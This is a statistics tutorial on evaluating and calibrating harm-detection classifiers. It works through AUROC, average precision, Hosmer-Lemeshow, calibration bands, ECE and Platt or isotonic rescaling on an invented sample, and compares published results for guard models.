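The 40 harmful conversations account for 96 percent of that variance, so labelling ten times as many harmless conversations would barely narrow the interval. Doubling the number of harmful ones would cut the standard error to about 0.027.

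The bootstrap gives an interval without a formula. The company draws 1,000 conversations at random from its sample, putting each one back before the next draw, and recalculates the AUROC. It repeats this a few thousand times, and the middle 95 percent of the results form the interval. Van Calster and colleagues used 1,000 repetitions for their ovarian tumour model and got an AUROC of 0.91, with an interval of 0.89 to 0.93. Their sample of 894 women was slightly smaller than the company's invented sample, but 434 of the women had malignant tumours.

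The bootstrap also works for measures that have no convenient formula. If some users wrote several conversations, the company can draw users instead of conversations, so that each user's conversations stay together.

### What AUROC hides

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the classifier flags, or 1 minus specificity. AUROC is the area under this curve. Neither axis shows precision, the share of flagged cases that are harmful.

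| Tiers flagged (invented data) | Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 27.5% | 4.1% | 22% |
| 4 and 5 | 0.60 | 45% | 13.8% | 12% |
| 3 to 5 | 0.30 | 75% | 28.1% | 10% |
| 2 to 5 | 0.10 | 90% | 58.8% | 6% |
| All | 0.02 | 100% | 100% | 4% |

At a threshold of 0.60, the classifier leaves 86 percent of harmless conversations unflagged. Because harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones 24 to 1, it still raises 132 false alarms while correctly flagging 18 harmful conversations. A reviewer would find harm in only 12 percent of the flagged conversations, and the classifier misses 22 of the 40 harmful ones.

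Precision follows from the two ROC axes and the base rate, π:

precision = recall × π / (recall × π + false positive rate × (1 − π))

With the same recall and false positive rate, precision would be 77 percent if half of the invented conversations were harmful and 1.3 percent if 0.4 percent were. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example from a simulation. One point on a classifier's ROC curve had a precision of 0.87 when one case in 10 was positive, but 0.39 when one in 100 was.

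Therefore, even a very high AUROC does not prove that a classifier is useful. Van Calster and colleagues make this point for both common and rare outcomes.

### Precision-recall curves and average precision

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at each threshold. A random score would produce a flat line at the base rate, so the curve for the invented sample should be compared with a baseline of 4 percent, not 50 percent.

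Average precision summarises the curve in one number. Going from the highest threshold to the lowest, the analyst multiplies each gain in recall by the precision at that threshold and adds the results:

0.275 × 0.22 + 0.175 × 0.12 + 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.06 + 0.10 × 0.04 = 0.12

The invented classifier's average precision is about three times the 0.04 expected from a random score.

Researchers often use "average precision" interchangeably with AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, but the result can depend on how it is calculated. Saito and Rehmsmeier explain that joining points on this curve with straight lines is wrong, because precision follows a curved path between them as more cases are flagged. Using the curved path gives 0.136 for the invented table. Straight lines give 0.140, or 0.25 if the software starts the curve at a precision of 100 percent, as some programs do.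 *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* reports "average precision" calculated with straight lines, so the name alone doesn't identify the method. The differences are largest when a classifier gives few distinct scores.

### Looking only at low false positive rates

A company that can review only a few false alarms can instead report recall at a fixed false positive rate, which leaves out how the classifier performs when it flags half of all traffic. In the invented table, no threshold gives a false positive rate of exactly 5 percent, but flagging all of tier 5 and a random tenth of tier 4 would come close, with a recall of 29 percent. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the company could flag a quarter of tier 5 and would catch about 7 percent of harmful conversations. Even at that rate, a million conversations with a 4 percent base rate would produce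 9,600 false alarms.

Partial AUROC summarizes recall over a range of low false positive rates. For the invented classifier, the area under the ROC curve up to a false positive rate of 10 percent is 0.025 out of a possible 0.1, so recall averages 25 percent over that range. McClish's correction rescales the area so that a random score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The invented classifier gets 0.61.

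Richardson and colleagues simulated two classifiers with the same AUROC, one of which was much better at the top of its ranking. The two had different partial AUROCs, and these values did not change with the base rate. Van Calster and colleagues object that partial AUROC's cut-off is arbitrary, because the tolerable false positive rate depends on the base rate and on recall. This objection is weaker when a company has a fixed reviewing budget, because it can set the cut-off before looking at the results, based on how many conversations its reviewers can read.

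### The dispute over rare harms

Many researchers believe that when positive cases are rare, AUROC overstates a classifier's performance and AUPRC is the better measure. For *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024), McDermott, Zhang and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made this claim. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and 135 cited only papers that did not make the claim.

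Richardson and colleagues tested how the share of positive cases affects AUROC and AUPRC by simulating three classifiers of different quality on 10,000 cases, with 50, 10 or 1 percent positive. Over 1,000 repetitions, each classifier's typical AUROC stayed the same as positive cases became rarer, while its AUPRC fell sharply. Subtracting the base rate from AUPRC, or dividing AUPRC by the base rate, did not remove the effect.

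The simulation drew harmless cases from the same distribution of scores every time, which is the right way to isolate the effect of rarity. But harmful cases may be rare in real traffic because it is full of greetings and recipes, which any classifier scores low. The two situations have opposite effects on the invented sample.

| Invented sample | AUROC | Average precision | Precision at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
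| Original | 0.77 | 0.12 | 12% |
| Ten times as many harmless conversations, spread over the tiers as before | 0.77 | 0.015 | 1.3% |
| 9,000 extra harmless conversations, all in tier 1 | 0.93 | 0.12 | 12% |

In the third row, AUROC rises although the flags at 0.60 are the same. AUROC can look impressive on such data, as its critics say, but this is because of the easy cases rather than the rarity of harm. Average precision is no more reliable as a general measure, since it falls by seven eighths in the second row with no change in how the classifier scores harmful or harmless conversations.

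McDermott and colleagues also point out that the measures reward developers for fixing different mistakes. Suppose a classifier ranks ten cases and places the two harmful ones second and eighth. Moving either one up a place fixes one wrongly ordered pair.

| Places of the two harmful cases (invented) | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 8 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| 1 and 8 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 2 and 7 | 0.63 | 0.39 |

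AUROC rises equally for both corrections, while average precision rises 14 times as much for the one at the top of the ranking. McDermott and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds generally for corrections to neighbouring pairs. They recommend AUROC when nobody knows how a model will be used, or when misses are especially harmful, because missed cases have low scores. They recommend AUPRC when false alarms do much more harm than misses and fairness between groups is not a concern.

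The fairness condition matters because the highest scores often belong to groups with a high base rate. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with positive rates of 5 and 1 percent and repeatedly chose the best of 15 random changes to the ranking. Choosing by AUROC improved the ranking within both groups, while choosing by AUPRC improved it in the 5 percent group and made it worse in the 1 percent group. The evidence from four real data sets was weaker, with mixed results where the groups had similar base rates. Still, a company serving the hypothetical languages A and B, with harm rates of 2 and 10 percent, could neglect language A by selecting classifiers on average precision.

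This work has not settled the matter. *ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, still calls AUPRC far more informative at low base rates and warns that AUROC can be misleadingly high. *Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* used AUPRC as its main measure because a model that rarely predicts the outcome correctly can still have a low false positive rate. That is true, but such a model would also have low recall, so its low false positive rate alone would not produce a high AUROC.

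*Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects AUROC for the stronger reason that most flags can be wrong even when the false positive rate is small. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which cites McDermott and colleagues, concludes that neither measure is always better and that neither shows how much work false alarms create.

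*meval* (2025), a paper on a statistical toolbox, includes one attempt to fix problems with AUPRC, the precision-recall-gain curve, which rescales both axes so that the base rate counts as zero. The area under this curve is measured from the point where recall equals the base rate, but a small sample with rare harms may have no threshold with recall that low. In the invented table, for example, the strictest threshold already has a recall of 27.5 percent, against a base rate of 4 percent.

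For the invented company, AUROC with its interval is the better measure of ranking, while the threshold table better shows what reviewers will face. If the company also reports average precision, it should include the base rate and avoid comparing average precision across samples with different base rates.

### Comparing two classifiers on the same conversations

Suppose the company tests a second classifier on the same 1,000 conversations and gets an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.77 for the first. Each AUROC has a standard error of 0.038. If the two results had come from separate samples, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.038² + 0.038²), or 0.054, and the difference of 0.06 would not be statistically significant (z = 1.1, p = 0.26).

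But both classifiers scored the same conversations, and a sample with unusually obvious harms would raise both AUROCs. The paired version of DeLong's method accounts for this. It calculates each conversation's share of correctly ranked pairs under both classifiers, measures how much the two sets of shares vary together, and subtracts that shared variation from the variance of the difference between the AUROCs. If the correlation between the two AUROC estimates is 0.7, the standard error falls to 0.054 × √(1 − 0.7), or 0.029. The same difference in AUROC then gives z = 2.0 and p = 0.04.

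To compare the classifiers' decisions at a threshold, the company can use McNemar's test, which ignores the cases on which they agree. If neither classifier is better, each should be right on about half of the remaining cases. The table shows invented results for both classifiers at their chosen thresholds.

| Invented results | Both flag | Only first flags | Only second flags | Neither flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
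| 40 harmful conversations | 15 | 3 | 9 | 13 |
| 960 harmless conversations | 100 | 32 | 68 | 760 |

The second classifier has higher recall than the first, 60 percent against 45. But of the 12 harmful cases that only one classifier flagged, the second flagged 9 and the first flagged 3, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.15). The second classifier also raises more false alarms. Of the 100 harmless cases that only one classifier flagged, the second flagged 68 and the first flagged 32, which is clear evidence of a difference (p = 0.0003).

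The company should test harmful and harmless conversations separately. A combined test would compare overall accuracy, and the first classifier would score higher (p = 0.005) because it flags fewer harmless conversations. A classifier that never flagged anything would score higher still, because it would classify 96 percent of conversations correctly.

McNemar's test also doesn't distinguish a better ranking from a looser threshold. The second classifier flags 17.5 percent of harmless conversations. If the first classifier also flagged a random quarter of tier 3, it would have about the same false positive rate, and its recall would rise to about 53 percent. So roughly half of the 15-point difference in recall comes from where the company set the threshold.

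### Asking people which case is riskier

AUROC never compares two harmful cases, so it can't show whether a classifier ranks a death threat above an insult. Comparing harmful cases directly can show this. In August 2026, five annotators judged 600 pairs for the SafeAtlas guard of Wang and colleagues. Their judgments agreed with the guard's scores more often at each step as the gap between the two scores widened.

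| Gap between scores | People agreed with the score | People called a tie | People chose the other case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 points | 34.4% | 37.5% | 28.1% |
| 5 to under 15 | 52.5% | 27.8% | 19.7% |
| 15 to under 30 | 86.8% | 5.5% | 7.7% |
| 30 to under 50 | 90.8% | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| 50 or more | 96.6% | 0.7% | 2.7% |

Ties do not fully explain the low agreement at small gaps. When the scores were under 5 points apart and people chose one case as riskier, they agreed with the guard only 55 percent of the time, little better than chance. The score becomes much more reliable once the gap reaches 15 points.

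An earlier check tested the five levels used to train the guard. For pairs of cases one level apart, three annotators agreed with the order 61.8 percent of the time and reversed it 15.8 percent. The trained guard's predictions were somewhat closer to human judgement than its training labels were. When five people assigned levels to another 600 cases, their most common choice matched the guard's prediction in 59.8 percent of cases and the original training label in 52.5 percent.

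A company could run the same kind of comparison on its own traffic, but it would need to choose the pairs deliberately. If 4 percent of conversations were harmful, about 92 percent of random pairs would contain two harmless conversations, and reviewers would probably call most of those pairs ties.

### How well current guard models rank

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compares the rankings produced by 13 guards on six public data sets. The guards include the paper's own LLaDA-Guard, which compares how easily a text can be reconstructed under the labels "safe" and "unsafe". The table gives AUPRC, multiplied by 100, for five of the guards. ToxicChat, OpenAI Moderation and XSTest contain prompts, and the other three data sets contain responses.

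| Guard | ToxicChat | OpenAI Moderation | XSTest | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | XSTest-Response | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 89.8 | 86.2 | 98.7 | 97.8 | 93.6 | 98.4 | 94.1 |
| WildGuard 7B | 83.8 | 85.2 | 98.9 | 97.8 | 93.1 | 97.6 | 92.7 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 84.5 | 85.7 | 96.9 | 97.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 92.7 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 80.0 | 88.7 | 91.0 | 88.4 | 86.8 | 91.2 | 87.7 |
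| Llama Guard 4 12B | 56.0 | 79.4 | 90.3 | 95.1 | 89.4 | 94.1 | 84.1 |

Qwen3Guard 8B has the highest average of the 13 models, but the 4B version is only 0.02 points behind, a gap far too small to show which ranks cases better. The order also depends on the dataset. ShieldGemma 9B is best on OpenAI Moderation but well behind on SafeRLHF.

The columns can't be compared because AUPRC depends on the base rate. According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, about 7 percent of ToxicChat's test prompts are toxic, while 200 of XSTest's 450 prompts are unsafe. A random ranking would therefore get an AUPRC of about 7 on ToxicChat and 44 on XSTest. Llama Guard 4 gets 56 and 90, but this difference doesn't show that it ranks ToxicChat prompts less well.

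A classifier can rank cases well and still make poor decisions at the standard threshold of 0.5. Lek and colleagues also report F1, which combines precision and recall at that threshold. On ToxicChat, Qwen3Guard 8B has a higher AUPRC than LLaDA-Guard (89.8 against 84.5) but a lower F1 (68.9 against 77.6). Moving Qwen3Guard's threshold might improve its decisions without changing the model.

Other comparisons reduce each guard's output to a yes or no. Artificial Analysis tested guards on 7,232 prompts from three data sets and reported recall and specificity separately. It worked with NVIDIA, which makes some of the guards. These results are useful for choosing a guard to run as supplied, but they don't measure how the guard ranks the cases it flags.

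The benchmark by Harsh and colleagues lists a "ROC-AUC" for each of its 14 guards, the highest being 0.73 for NVIDIA's Nemotron. Each value equals the average of the guard's recall and specificity, which is the area under a curve with a single threshold. The same calculation for the invented classifier at a threshold of 0.60 gives 0.66 instead of 0.77, because it ignores differences between tiers on the same side of the threshold.

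The choice of data also affects these values. All 35,938 safe samples come from one collection, RealToxicityPrompts, while 27 percent of the unsafe samples come from three others. A guard could therefore rank the unsafe sample higher in more than a quarter of the pairs just by recognising the style of its source. The labels in RealToxicityPrompts come from another classifier's toxicity scores, so any mistakes a guard shares with that classifier would count as correct.

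## Checking whether scores match harm rates

The invented classifier ranks conversations fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.771. But a company that sets thresholds by weighing false alarms against missed harms also needs the scores to be accurate probabilities of harm.

Sadatsafavi and Petkau (2023), in *Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks*, describe four levels of calibration, from coarse to fine:

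- Mean calibration: the average score equals the overall harm rate.
- Weak calibration: the scores are also neither too extreme nor too cautious overall.
- Moderate calibration: at every score, the harm rate equals the score.
- Strong calibration: this also holds within every subgroup of cases.

The researchers who proposed these levels consider strong calibration unachievable and recommend aiming for moderate calibration. The coarse checks come first because they need the fewest labels and because a classifier that fails them can't pass the finer ones.

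### The total, the intercept and the slope

The simplest check is to divide the observed number of harmful conversations by the number the scores predict. In the invented data this is 40 / 188, or 0.21, so harm is about a fifth as common as predicted. The 95 percent interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.28, well below 1, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

A ratio of 1 would not prove that the individual scores are right, because errors in different tiers can cancel. A method from the statistician David Cox, which Austin and Steyerberg (2013), in *Graphical assessment of internal and external calibration of logistic regression models*, describe, looks for this. It relates the log-odds of harm to the log-odds of the score:

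log-odds of harm = a + b × log-odds of score

For calibrated scores, the intercept a is 0 and the slope b is 1. The company can first fix the slope at 1 and find the intercept that makes the total predicted number of harmful conversations correct. For the invented data, this intercept is −2.52, which multiplies the odds of every score by 0.08. The adjusted scores predict 40 harmful conversations in total, but they predict 21 in tier 5, where reviewers found 11, and fewer than one in tier 1, where reviewers found 4.

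If the company lets the slope vary too, the best fit has an intercept of −2.46 and a slope of 0.54, with a 95 percent interval from 0.37 to 0.70. A slope below 1 means the scores are too extreme. Risk does differ between tiers, but by less than the scores imply.

### Adjusting for a different base rate

When scores are too high, a common reason is that developers trained the classifier on data with far more harm than real traffic contains. For instance, Lek and colleagues trained LLaDA-Guard on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, and their formula for its probability of "unsafe" assumes that the two are equally common.

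Bayes' rule gives the correction. The odds that a conversation is harmful equal the odds before anyone reads it, multiplied by the strength of the evidence in it. In balanced training data, where half of the conversations are harmful, the starting odds are 1. With a base rate of 4 percent, they are 0.04 / 0.96, or 1 to 24. If the invented classifier learned from balanced data, the company should divide the odds of each score by 24. A score of 0.90 has odds of 9, which become 0.375, or a probability of 27 percent.

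| Tier (invented data) | Score | Adjusted score | Observed harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 2 | 10% | 0.5% | 2% |
| 3 | 30% | 1.8% | 8% |
| 4 | 60% | 5.9% | 7% |
| 5 | 90% | 27.3% | 22% |

The adjusted scores predict about 24 harmful conversations, which is now too few. They are too low in the first four tiers and too high in tier 5. Scores that are too extreme would produce this pattern, but a difference in base rate alone would not. The slope of 0.54 had already suggested that the scores were too extreme.

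The adjustment assumes that harmful and harmless conversations in the traffic each resemble their counterparts in the training data, and that only the proportions differ. This is often doubtful because developers tend to train guards on harmless prompts that look dangerous, while most harmless traffic does not look dangerous. The adjustment is still useful when a company knows its base rate but has too few labels to estimate a slope.

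### The reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots the observed harm rate against the score. Scores are calibrated where the points fall on the diagonal and too high where they fall below it. The diagram for the invented classifier has only five points, all below the diagonal, with the largest gaps in tiers 4 and 5.

The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap between score and observed rate, weighted by the number of cases in each group:

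0.4 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.08 + 0.15 × 0.22 + 0.1 × 0.53 + 0.05 × 0.68 = 0.148

On average, then, a conversation's score is about 15 percentage points away from its tier's harm rate. ECE does not measure ranking. A classifier that scored every conversation 0.04 would have an ECE of zero on this sample but would be useless for finding harm.

When scores are continuous, the analyst must group them into bins or draw a smooth curve through the outcomes. Austin and Steyerberg compared the two methods in simulations. Ten equal groups and a smoother called loess showed the same pattern on average, but the ten groups gave noisier results. When only 1 percent of cases had the outcome, calibration was hard to judge from 500 or 1,000 cases. At 10 percent, the curves were reliable over the range that held most of the cases but unreliable among the few with the highest predictions, which is where most of a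 safety classifier's decisions fall. The invented sample, with 1,000 conversations and a base rate of 4 percent, falls between these two rates.

Sadatsafavi and Petkau test calibration without bins or smoothing. They sort the cases by score and keep a running total of outcome minus score, which should stay near zero if the scores are calibrated. For the adjusted invented scores, the total rises to 18.8 by the end of tier 4 and then falls to 16.1, because the scores are too low in every tier except tier 5. The researchers test separately whether the total ends too far from zero and whether it strays too far along the way, then combine the two p-values. The test is designed for scores with few ties, and its standard p-values need a fairly large sample. The researchers suggest that score × (1 − score), summed over all cases, should be at least 30. The sum is only 20 for the adjusted invented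 scores, so the company would have to calculate p-values by simulating outcomes from the scores.

### The Hosmer-Lemeshow test

The traditional test of calibration resembles the chi-square test, but its expected counts come from the classifier's own scores instead of the overall harm rate. For groups with n cases and an average score of p, the statistic is

HL = Σ (O − n × p)² / (n × p × (1 − p))

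For the invented data, the chi-square statistic is 2 + 21 + 35 + 117 + 257, or about 432. If the scores were calibrated, it would average about 5 and exceed 11.1 in 5 percent of samples. The base-rate adjustment lowers it to about 90, which is still far too high for calibrated scores.

With continuous scores, analysts usually form ten groups of equal size, and the result can depend on where the boundaries fall. In another invented example, 18 of 200 conversations with a score of 0.05 are harmful, as are 12 of 200 with a score of 0.10. The scores predict 10 and 20 harmful conversations. Treating the two sets as separate groups gives a statistic of 10.3 and a p-value of 0.006. Combining them into one group gives a statistic of zero, because the observed and predicted totals are both 30. The test also doesn't show whether scores are too high or too low. Sadatsafavi and Petkau say it has fallen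 out of favour because of these two weaknesses.

In large samples, the test can also reject a classifier over a very small error. If a tier has a score of 0.040 and a true harm rate of 0.042, the difference adds about 0.1 to the test statistic with 1,000 conversations and about 104 with a million. With a million, the test would reject the classifier, even though a difference of two conversations in a thousand is too small to change any company's decision. With few labels, a badly calibrated classifier can pass.

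### Bands that limit the size of the error

It is more useful to know how wrong the scores could be. *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions* (Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues, 2022) introduces a confidence band for the true harm rate at all scores simultaneously. Like isotonic regression, the method assumes that harm rates never fall as scores rise.

If we assume that harm rates never fall from one tier to the next higher one, data from neighbouring tiers can help set the limits on each tier's rate. For example, the average rate over tiers 3 and 4 is at least as high as tier 3's rate, so an upper limit for the two tiers together is also an upper limit for tier 3 and every tier below it. The method calculates an exact upper limit for each run of neighbouring tiers and gives each tier the lowest one that applies to it. Lower limits work the same way in reverse.

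Five tiers make 15 such runs, with 30 limits in total. To keep the chance of any error at 5 percent, each limit is allowed an error chance of one-thirtieth of that, or about 0.17 percent. The results for the original invented scores are as follows.

| Tier (invented data) | Score | Observed harm rate | Top of the 95% band | Score too high by at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% | 3.3% | – |
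| 2 | 10% | 2% | 5.7% | 4 points |
| 3 | 30% | 8% | 13.8% | 16 points |
| 4 | 60% | 7% | 17.8% | 42 points |
| 5 | 90% | 22% | 43% | 47 points |

The company learns much more from this band than from a Hosmer-Lemeshow statistic of 432. The score in tier 1 may be about right, while the score in tier 4 is at least 42 points too high. However, the band is wide, running from 8 to 43 percent for tier 5. Dimitriadis and colleagues say their method needs at least 5,000 cases to give reasonably narrow bands.

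"Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions" tests confidence bands for the true risk at each predicted risk. It uses American birth records from 2017 and three models that predict whether a baby will weigh less than 2,500 grams. The models were fitted to about 2.9 million births and checked on another million. The Hosmer-Lemeshow test rejected all three with p-values of practically zero. However, the first model's band always included the predicted risk. When that model predicted a 5 percent risk, the band put the true risk between 4.6 and 6.7 percent, which is probably accurate enough for most purposes. The other two bands showed that one model was wrong for predictions above 20 percent and the other for predictions below 10 percent, the range that probably matters most to doctors.

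The band assumes that the harm rate doesn't fall as the score rises. If it does fall, the band's lower limit can be above its upper limit, which is a sign that the assumption is wrong. This happened with the second birth-weight model for predictions between 0.1 and 2.7 percent.

A conventional test can reject calibration but never confirm it, because a non-significant result may only mean that the sample is small. In *Calibration Bands for Mean Estimates within the Exponential Dispersion Family*, Delong, Gatti and Wüthrich (2025) use bands to build two kinds of test, one with the null hypothesis that the model is calibrated and one with the null hypothesis that it is not. For the second kind, a company could decide in advance that errors of up to 3 percentage points are acceptable, and approve the scores only if the whole band lies within 3 points of the diagonal. With more labels, a classifier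 with small errors within this limit is more likely to pass, whereas the Hosmer-Lemeshow test is more likely to reject it. Delong and colleagues also extend the bands to other kinds of outcome, including counts.

### What the Brier score adds

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, with 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Lower is better. It rewards both calibration and ranking, and it splits into three parts:

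Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each tier's score and its harm rate. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each tier's harm rate and the base rate. Uncertainty is π × (1 − π), where π is the base rate, and no classifier can change it. For the invented data:

0.0964 = 0.0604 − 0.0024 + 0.0384

A classifier that gave every conversation a score of 0.04 would get a Brier score of 0.0384, much better than the invented classifier's 0.0964. The decomposition shows that the poor result is due to the values of the scores. If the company replaced each score with the tier's true harm rate, the miscalibration would disappear and the Brier score would fall to 0.0360, slightly better than the constant classifier's.

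The improvement looks small because harm is rare. Even a perfect classifier could improve on the constant score by only 0.0384. Small differences in Brier score can therefore matter on real traffic, and comparing Brier scores between samples with different base rates is misleading.

With continuous scores, the first two parts depend on the choice of bins. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2022) uses isotonic regression instead, so the data determine the groups. This method also guarantees that neither part is negative. For the invented data, it gives the same values to four decimal places.

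### Why ECE is too high in small samples

Even a perfectly calibrated classifier has a positive ECE in a finite sample. A tier with a true harm rate of 8 percent will rarely contain exactly 8 percent harmful conversations, and ECE counts a gap in either direction as error. If the harm rates in the table were the true rates and the invented classifier's scores equalled them, its ECE would still average about 0.010 in samples of 1,000 and 0.034 in samples of 100.

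The first of these is negligible next to 0.148, but it matters when two good classifiers have similar results or when someone splits a sample into many small groups. More bins make the problem worse, because each bin holds fewer cases. Too few bins cause the opposite error, because scores that are too high and too low can cancel out within a wide bin. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derived limits on the total bias and found the number of bins that minimises those limits, both for bins of equal width and for bins with equal numbers of cases.

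*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) measures the bias in ECE by simulation. The researchers choose a true relationship between score and outcome, generate samples from it, and compare the average ECE with the known error. A company can run a similar simulation with its own scores by generating outcomes as if each score were the true probability, then calculating the ECE. Repeating this a thousand times shows what ECE a perfectly calibrated classifier would get.

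*V-ECE* (2026) removes the upward bias by splitting the data. It uses the first part only to judge whether scores of a given size are too high or too low, and the second to measure the average gap in that direction. If the scores are calibrated, the gaps in the second part are equally likely to go either way, so the estimate centres on zero. A wrong judgement can only lower the expected result, so the method may underestimate a real error but should not indicate one where none exists.

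### Confidence in the label and probability of harm

Many papers on guard models report a different ECE from the one above. They turn the guard's output into a label, "safe" or "unsafe", and treat the larger of p and 1 − p as the guard's confidence in that label. A score of 0.10 becomes 90 percent confidence in "safe", and a score of 0.90 becomes 90 percent confidence in "unsafe". They then compare this confidence with the share of labels that are correct.

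Checking confidence instead of the probability of harm can hide large errors when harm is rare. In the invented data, tiers 2 and 5 both have a confidence of 90 percent, but the label is right for 294 of the 300 conversations in tier 2 and only 11 of the 50 in tier 5. When the two tiers are combined, the label is right for 305 of 350 conversations, or 87 percent, so the 68-point error in tier 5 shrinks to a gap of about 3 points. The ECE is 0.100 for confidence and 0.148 for the probability of harm.

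Hu also calculates the confidence version separately for harmful and benign items. For Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model that flagged 85 percent of benign items, the error was 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on benign ones. For OLMo-2-7B, which missed more than half of the harmful items, the errors were 0.310 and 0.063 respectively. The split shows which kind of mistake a model makes with confidence, but it is not a fair test of calibration, because even a perfectly calibrated classifier would give some harmful conversations a score of 0.04, and each would count as a confident error within the harmful group.

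A company that sets thresholds on the probability of harm should calculate ECE from that probability. Most published figures for guard models instead show how far to trust a guard's label.

### How well calibrated are guard models?

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guards on 12 public benchmarks. The guards are now old, but the study covers many and reports each benchmark separately. All had a high expected calibration error (ECE) for confidence. The lowest average ECE was 14.4 percent for prompts, from WildGuard, and 11.4 percent for responses, from MD-Judge. Several guards made most of their predictions with confidence above 90 percent.

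The individual results behind these averages vary widely. The first Llama Guard had an ECE of 9.0 percent on OpenAI's moderation data and 68.1 percent on the prompts from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Calibration also varied with the model whose answers the guard was checking. On answers to jailbreak prompts, WildGuard's ECE was 9.2 percent for a Qwen model and 37.3 percent for the Koala model. Part of this spread may be due to the small-sample bias, since the researchers divided one data set among ten models.

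Hu's six general-purpose models were all overconfident, averaging 94 percent confidence but 74 percent accuracy. Four dedicated guards were better calibrated, with an average expected calibration error of 0.13 against 0.205 for the general-purpose models, after Hu excluded benchmarks that overlapped with the guards' training data. When the general-purpose models rated their confidence from 1 to 10, those ratings were better calibrated than the probabilities the models assigned to their answers.

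The most recent results come from Lek and colleagues, who compared LLaDA-Guard with 12 other guards in September 2026. The table shows five of the guards, with results averaged over seven data sets. Log loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability that the guard gave to the correct label.

| Guard | ECE (confidence) | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.0875 | 0.085 | 0.33 |
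| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.0951 | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.1091 | 0.104 | 0.48 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.1274 | 0.127 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.1384 | 0.113 | 0.48 |

LLaDA-Guard has the best average on all three measures, but it has the lowest ECE of the 13 guards on only one of the seven data sets. On OpenAI's moderation data, its ECE was 0.160, compared with 0.071 for Llama Guard 3. Qwen3Guard had the best ranking in the same study but has the worst ECE in this table. Lek and colleagues ran it in strict mode, which counts "controversial" content as unsafe, and this may explain some of its error on harmless prompts.

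Llama Guard 4's log loss is about five times LLaDA-Guard's, but its Brier score is only about 1.5 times as high. Log loss grows without limit as the probability given to the correct label approaches zero, while the squared error used in the Brier score can't exceed 1. A probability of 0.1 for the correct label gives a log loss of 2.3, and a probability of 0.001 gives 6.9. The gap suggests that Llama Guard 4 sometimes gives the correct label a probability close to zero.

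Lek and colleagues also measure the share of all examples that a guard labels wrongly with more than 90 percent confidence. This share was low for LLaDA-Guard and substantially higher for Qwen3Guard. In a separate test on 339 harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks, LLaDA-Guard raised no false alarms. WildGuard raised five, one of them with 99.4 percent confidence. Granite raised 20, but its average confidence in them was only 60 to 71 percent. Raising the threshold would remove many of Granite's false alarms but not WildGuard's most confident one.

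None of these figures shows how well a guard's scores would match harm rates in traffic where 4 percent of conversations are harmful. A few of the benchmarks contain no harm and the rest contain much more than that, and all three studies measure confidence in the label. A company therefore has to check calibration on its own labelled sample.

### Repairing the scores

A company can often fix bad calibration without retraining the classifier by fitting a formula that converts old scores into new ones. It usually does this by minimising log loss on a set of labelled cases. Three methods are common.

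Hu corrected the scores with temperature scaling, which divides all the log-odds by one constant, T. A T above 1 moves all scores towards 0.5, and a T below 1 moves them away from it. Hu's general-purpose models needed temperatures from 2.7 to 9.0.

The best temperature for the invented data is 1.00, so temperature scaling would leave the scores unchanged. Lowering the scores in tiers 4 and 5 requires a higher temperature, but lowering those in tiers 1 to 3 requires a lower one, and the two adjustments cancel almost exactly. Temperature scaling can't correct for a wrong base rate because it can't move a score from one side of 0.5 to the other. It worked for Hu because half of the items were harmful.

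Platt scaling fits an intercept and a slope, using the same equation as Cox's method. For the invented data, the new log-odds are 0.54 times the old log-odds, minus 2.46. Isotonic regression assumes no formula and replaces each score with its tier's pooled harm rate.

| Tier (invented data) | Original score | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression | Observed harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1% |
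| 2 | 10% | 2.6% | 2.0% | 2% |
| 3 | 30% | 5.1% | 7.6% | 8% |
| 4 | 60% | 9.6% | 7.6% | 7% |
| 5 | 90% | 21.7% | 22.0% | 22% |

After either repair, the company flags only tier 5 at a threshold of 0.10, which cuts the false alarms for each harmful conversation caught from nearly 16 to between three and four.

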